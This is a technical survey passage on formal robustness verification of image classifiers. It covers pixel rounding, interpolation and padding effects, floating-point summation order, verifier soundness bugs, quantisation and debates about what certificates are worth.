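When a program rotates a picture and saves it as an 8-bit image, it rounds each colour value to the nearest of 256 levels, which changes the value by up to 1/510, or about 0.002. The saved picture is therefore almost never one of the images that the rotation formula produces.

A small box around each transformed image covers the difference. The SP-layer gets one more parameter per pixel value and returns

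g_x(e) + r, with |rᵢ| ≤ 1/510 for every i.

Suppose e is a single parameter between −δ and δ, and backward substitution gives the lower bound w·e + v·r + c. Its minimum is

c − δ|w| − ‖v‖₁/510.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the coefficients in v have an average magnitude of 0.05, rounding lowers the bound on the margin by 3,072 × 0.05/510, or about 0.3. The box also widens the pre-activation ranges. Splitting the range of angles doesn't shrink the box, because every piece needs the same one.

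This allowance is too large for some verifiers. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network from the first section, CROWN's average certified L_∞ radius was 0.00169, less than 1/510 (about 0.00196). For an image with that radius, CROWN could not certify even the smallest rotation once rounding was included.

Rounding can also be larger than the perturbation. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, uses images 56 pixels wide and camera turns as small as 0.00025°. With a 60° field of view, such a turn moves the picture by less than 0.0003 pixel widths. If a program interpolated the new image, the turn would change each value by at most 0.0003, about a seventh of the possible rounding error. (MetaRoom instead projects a cloud of points, so a value can change by more when a point crosses into another pixel.)

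If a real camera tilts, the radius of the box has to double from 1/510 to 1/255, before any allowance for sensor noise. Rounding puts each pixel value in the original photograph up to 1/510 away from the light that reached the sensor. Interpolation keeps the error within this limit because its weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but rounding the new photograph adds up to another 1/510. Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. The stored value is then up to 1/255 too low and never too high, so a box of radius 1/510 centred on the exact value misses half of the possible errors.

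For simple colour changes, running the network on every possible image avoids the box. If software brightens an 8-bit image and saves it again, every pixel that isn't clipped moves by the same whole number of levels. Shifts of up to 0.1 of the full range either way therefore produce at most 53 different images. Contrast requires more runs because brighter pixels move further. When the contrast changes by up to 10%, a pixel at level k moves to between 0.9k and 1.1k, so it crosses at most 0.2k + 1 rounding thresholds. Summing over all 256 levels gives fewer than 7,000 images, regardless of image size.

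### Interpolation, padding and order

Two programs can rotate the same picture by the same angle and return different images. Suppose an output pixel's source point lies a quarter of a pixel to the right of a white pixel's center and a quarter of a pixel below it, and all the other pixels are black. Bilinear interpolation, which DeepG uses, gives the output pixel a value of 0.563, while Semantify-NN's distance weights give 0.607. The difference is 11 levels, far more than the rounding box allows.

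The centre of rotation also matters. In an image 28 pixels wide, the centre lies halfway between two columns and two rows. If a program rotates the image by 30° about one of the nearest pixels instead, every point lands 0.37 pixel widths from its correct position. At a sharp edge, this can change a pixel's value by more than a third of the brightness range. Durand and colleagues list half-pixel corrections among their changes to the algorithm of Batten and colleagues.

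Padding is the rule for filling in parts of the new image that the original doesn't show. Durand and colleagues compared five rules for a camera that turns sideways, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the percentage of images that they verified:

| Range of turns | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge pixels | Reflect the image | Wrap around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
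| 0° to 5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

For the smaller range, replacing black padding with reflection padding raised the result from 34% to 42% with the same network and rotations. Durand and colleagues explain that stark borders make the images less like the training data. On traffic signs, where they had verified nothing with black padding, reflection padding made no difference.

A turning camera brings a new part of the scene into view, which none of the five rules describes. The verifier can cover any possible content by letting each missing value range from 0 to 1. This gives a box of radius 0.5, which is 255 times the rounding allowance. If a turn brings in two of a CIFAR-10 image's 32 columns, 192 values vary this way. With coefficients of similar size, they lower the bound on the margin 16 times as much as rounding the whole image does. It is better to start from a larger photograph and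 crop it after the turn, which needs no padding.

The order of operations can also change the result. With black padding, rotating and then brightening by 0.1 leaves the corners at 0.1, whereas brightening first leaves them at 0. Clipping can also make the order matter. If a source point lies halfway between two neighbouring pixels with values 0.95 and 0.05, interpolating and then brightening by 0.1 gives 0.6. Brightening and clipping first changes the pixels to 1 and 0.15, so interpolation gives 0.575.

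Developers can detect such differences by running the SP-layer and the deployed preprocessing code on the same images and comparing the outputs. This takes little time but doesn't rule out a difference at an untested parameter value. If they can prove that the outputs never differ by more than η, adding a box of radius η makes the certificate valid for the deployed code, with the same kind of drawback as the rounding box.

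### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 gives 0, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 gives 4. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and it can vary from one run to the next.

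Careful verifiers account for their rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that these bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results too. They call a verifier practically sound if its bounds also hold for every result the deployed network can return. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rule as the deployed network. They prove that it can miss possible results if the order differs. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness because they use interval arithmetic to evaluate their final formulas.

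To test this, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the arithmetic was carried out. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in another. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 on the same GPU. They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images per network. The configurations included β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two components of α,β-CROWN.

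| What the altered behaviour depends on | Configurations with false certificates, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 |

The hardest network's altered behaviour did not appear in any of the eight computing environments tested, so its false certificates concern possible but unobserved results. The failure on precision is more serious because both precisions are in common use.

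These networks were deliberately altered, so the experiment is mainly a warning about networks from untrusted sources. Errors in ordinary networks are much smaller. When a computer adds n numbers and rounds each result to the nearest available value, the total error is at most (n − 1)·u·S, whatever the order of the additions. Here S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values, and u is the largest relative error of one addition, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 terms with S = 100, the limit is 0.006, and typical errors are far below it.

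Szász and colleagues do not propose a practically sound verifier. They expect one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, and suspect that finding the summation order with the lowest result is NP-hard. The error limit above suggests that a verifier could avoid finding that order, at the expense of looser bounds, by widening every neuron's range by (n − 1)·u·S, plus a little for the multiplications. If a network's weights are huge and cancel each other, this verifier would usually return "unknown" instead of a false proof. But hardware with lower precision needs a larger u, and software that computes convolutions by a different algorithm needs a separate error analysis.

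Competition organisers face a similar problem with counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers of earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, inputs have to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline input still depends on the implementation.

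### Small errors at a threshold

A ReLU never enlarges an error in its input, so a small error stays small unless later weights amplify it. But an activation function with a jump can enlarge even a tiny error near the threshold, for example by flipping a sign neuron's output.

If the error in the neuron's input is at most η, the verifier has to allow both outputs for inputs between −η and η. The two cases of a split then overlap, with z ≥ −η for output 1 and z ≤ η for output −1. This is sound for the deployed network, but the solver may report counterexamples that the network's actual arithmetic never produces.

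Many sums in a binarised network have no rounding error because they involve only whole numbers, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents exactly up to about 16.8 million. The order of addition therefore doesn't change the result. Rounding errors enter through the real-valued pixels in the first layer and the scaling between layers.

Rounding errors also affect the enumeration of switching points for a brightness change. Suppose one sign neuron switches at e = 0.1 and another at e = 0.1000000001. In exact arithmetic the first switches before the second, but the deployed network may switch them in the opposite order, which gives a pattern of outputs that the enumeration never tested. To be safe, the program has to test every combination of outputs for neurons whose switching points are closer together than the possible error.

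### Errors in the verifier

A programming error can produce false proofs unrelated to rounding. Such an error is hard to notice when one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision transformer benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of tests with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find, even with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each. The average distance from these inputs to the nearest correctly classified input was only 0.00026 in one network they examined and 0.00073 in another.

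α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of pixels with its mean. When they split on neurons, both tools "proved" all ten properties that had a planted counterexample. The cause was in auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to compute bounds. It assumed that the distance between neighbouring blocks always equals their width, and gave no warning when this was false. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 such properties on one tanh network and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs.

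Passing this test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The tools left most of the planted properties undecided within the 100-second limit, and an undecided property doesn't test the proof. The networks use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, so the test would not expose a wrong bounding line for a step function or an error in an SP-layer.

VNN-COMP has since adopted SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. Another competition benchmark translates 100 logical formulas into ReLU networks. Half of the formulas have solutions and half do not, so the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and false counterexamples.

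A more thorough solution is to prove the verifier itself correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. It describes three exploitable flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. Two were programming errors, one of which could produce a wrong Lipschitz constant for networks with small weights. The third came from floating-point arithmetic, which the new certifier avoids.

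### From a real-valued network to its quantised copy

Quantisation changes the network far more than floating-point rounding does. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that quantisation can remove a network's robustness or add robustness the original lacked, and that using more bits does not always make the quantised network more robust.

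One weight is enough to see why. Let the margin be 0.3x − 0.24, with x between 0.95 and 1.05, and round only the weight:

| Binary digits after the point | Rounded weight | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.057 |
| No rounding | 0.3 | 0.045 |

The original and the one-digit and four-digit copies are robust, but the two-digit and three-digit copies are not. If the constant is 0.29 instead of 0.24, the original is not robust, with a smallest margin of −0.005, but the four-digit copy is still robust, with a smallest margin of 0.007.

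A certificate for the original network also covers its quantised copy if the margin is larger than any change that quantisation can cause. However, a general bound on that change is usually too large to be useful. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/128. Each weight can change by up to 1/256, so the sum can change by up to about 3.9.

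Giving the verifier the rounded weights is better, since these are known exactly. Then only the rounding of activations needs bounding lines, and with eight bits these lines are close together. The verifier also has to model the clipping of values outside the number format's range, which it can express with ReLUs. The resulting certificate applies directly to the quantised network.

Quantisation removes one problem with floating-point arithmetic, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the format's range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible route to practically sound verification.

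### What is a certificate worth?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying L_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, respond to two common objections, that norm-bounded noise is too weak a threat because real attackers don't have to stay inside a small ball, and that it is too strong because it gives attackers control over every pixel. They consider robustness to such noise a minimum requirement for security-critical uses and a foundation for other kinds of robustness. They point out that methods for rotation also put a ball around its parameters, much as Semantify-NN does.

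That supports reusing the methods, but it doesn't show that a network robust to noise is also robust to other changes. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which both kinds of robustness improved together, but the evidence in earlier sections is less favourable. A traffic-sign classifier's noise limit poorly predicted how much haze it could withstand, and training an MNIST network against noise did not make it more robust to rotation.

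They also argue that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity in general. If a second network judges whether two images are similar, an attacker may fool both networks at once. This objection applies to learned perturbations such as snow, but not to perturbations with an exact formula, such as a hue shift or rotation.

The main advantage of certificates over attacks is that certificates remain valid when somebody invents a better attack. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks and verification as approaching the true robustness from opposite sides, so using both gives a lower and an upper limit on it.

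Mangal and colleagues state what the lower limit means for new images. If a classifier is both correct and certified on 60% of all the images it might receive, no attacker who stays within the certified radius can reduce its accuracy below 60%, provided that such small changes never alter an image's true class. In practice, the 60% is an estimate from test images. With 100 test images, as in many of the experiments above, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the true share is at least about 48%, at 95% confidence.

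A system can also run the verifier on every incoming image and reject those it can't certify. With norm-bounded noise, this protects against an attacker who has already changed the image. If the received image is within ε of the original, the original is within ε of the received image, so a certificate for the received image covers the original too. Semantic perturbations often can't be reversed this way, because the opposite change doesn't undo clipping or the blur from interpolation. The original may therefore lie outside the set that the verifier certifies, unless a box around each image covers the difference.

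Mangal and colleagues also consider certificates useful mainly for networks trained to be certifiable, because other networks take too long to verify. They cite the 2021 competition, where leading tools needed up to five minutes per property to settle 80% of the properties of a small residual network. This objection has become weaker for transformations with one parameter, since Super-DeepG took less than two seconds per image to certify rotations on networks that weren't trained for certification.

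Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They criticise the lack of clear criteria for choosing a certification method and warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect too much. They also describe a "paradox of detection without distinction". One difficulty of this kind is that a certificate shows only that nearby images get the same class. An attacker who can move an image further than the certified radius may reach a region where the classifier is consistently wrong, and the altered image then receives a valid certificate too.
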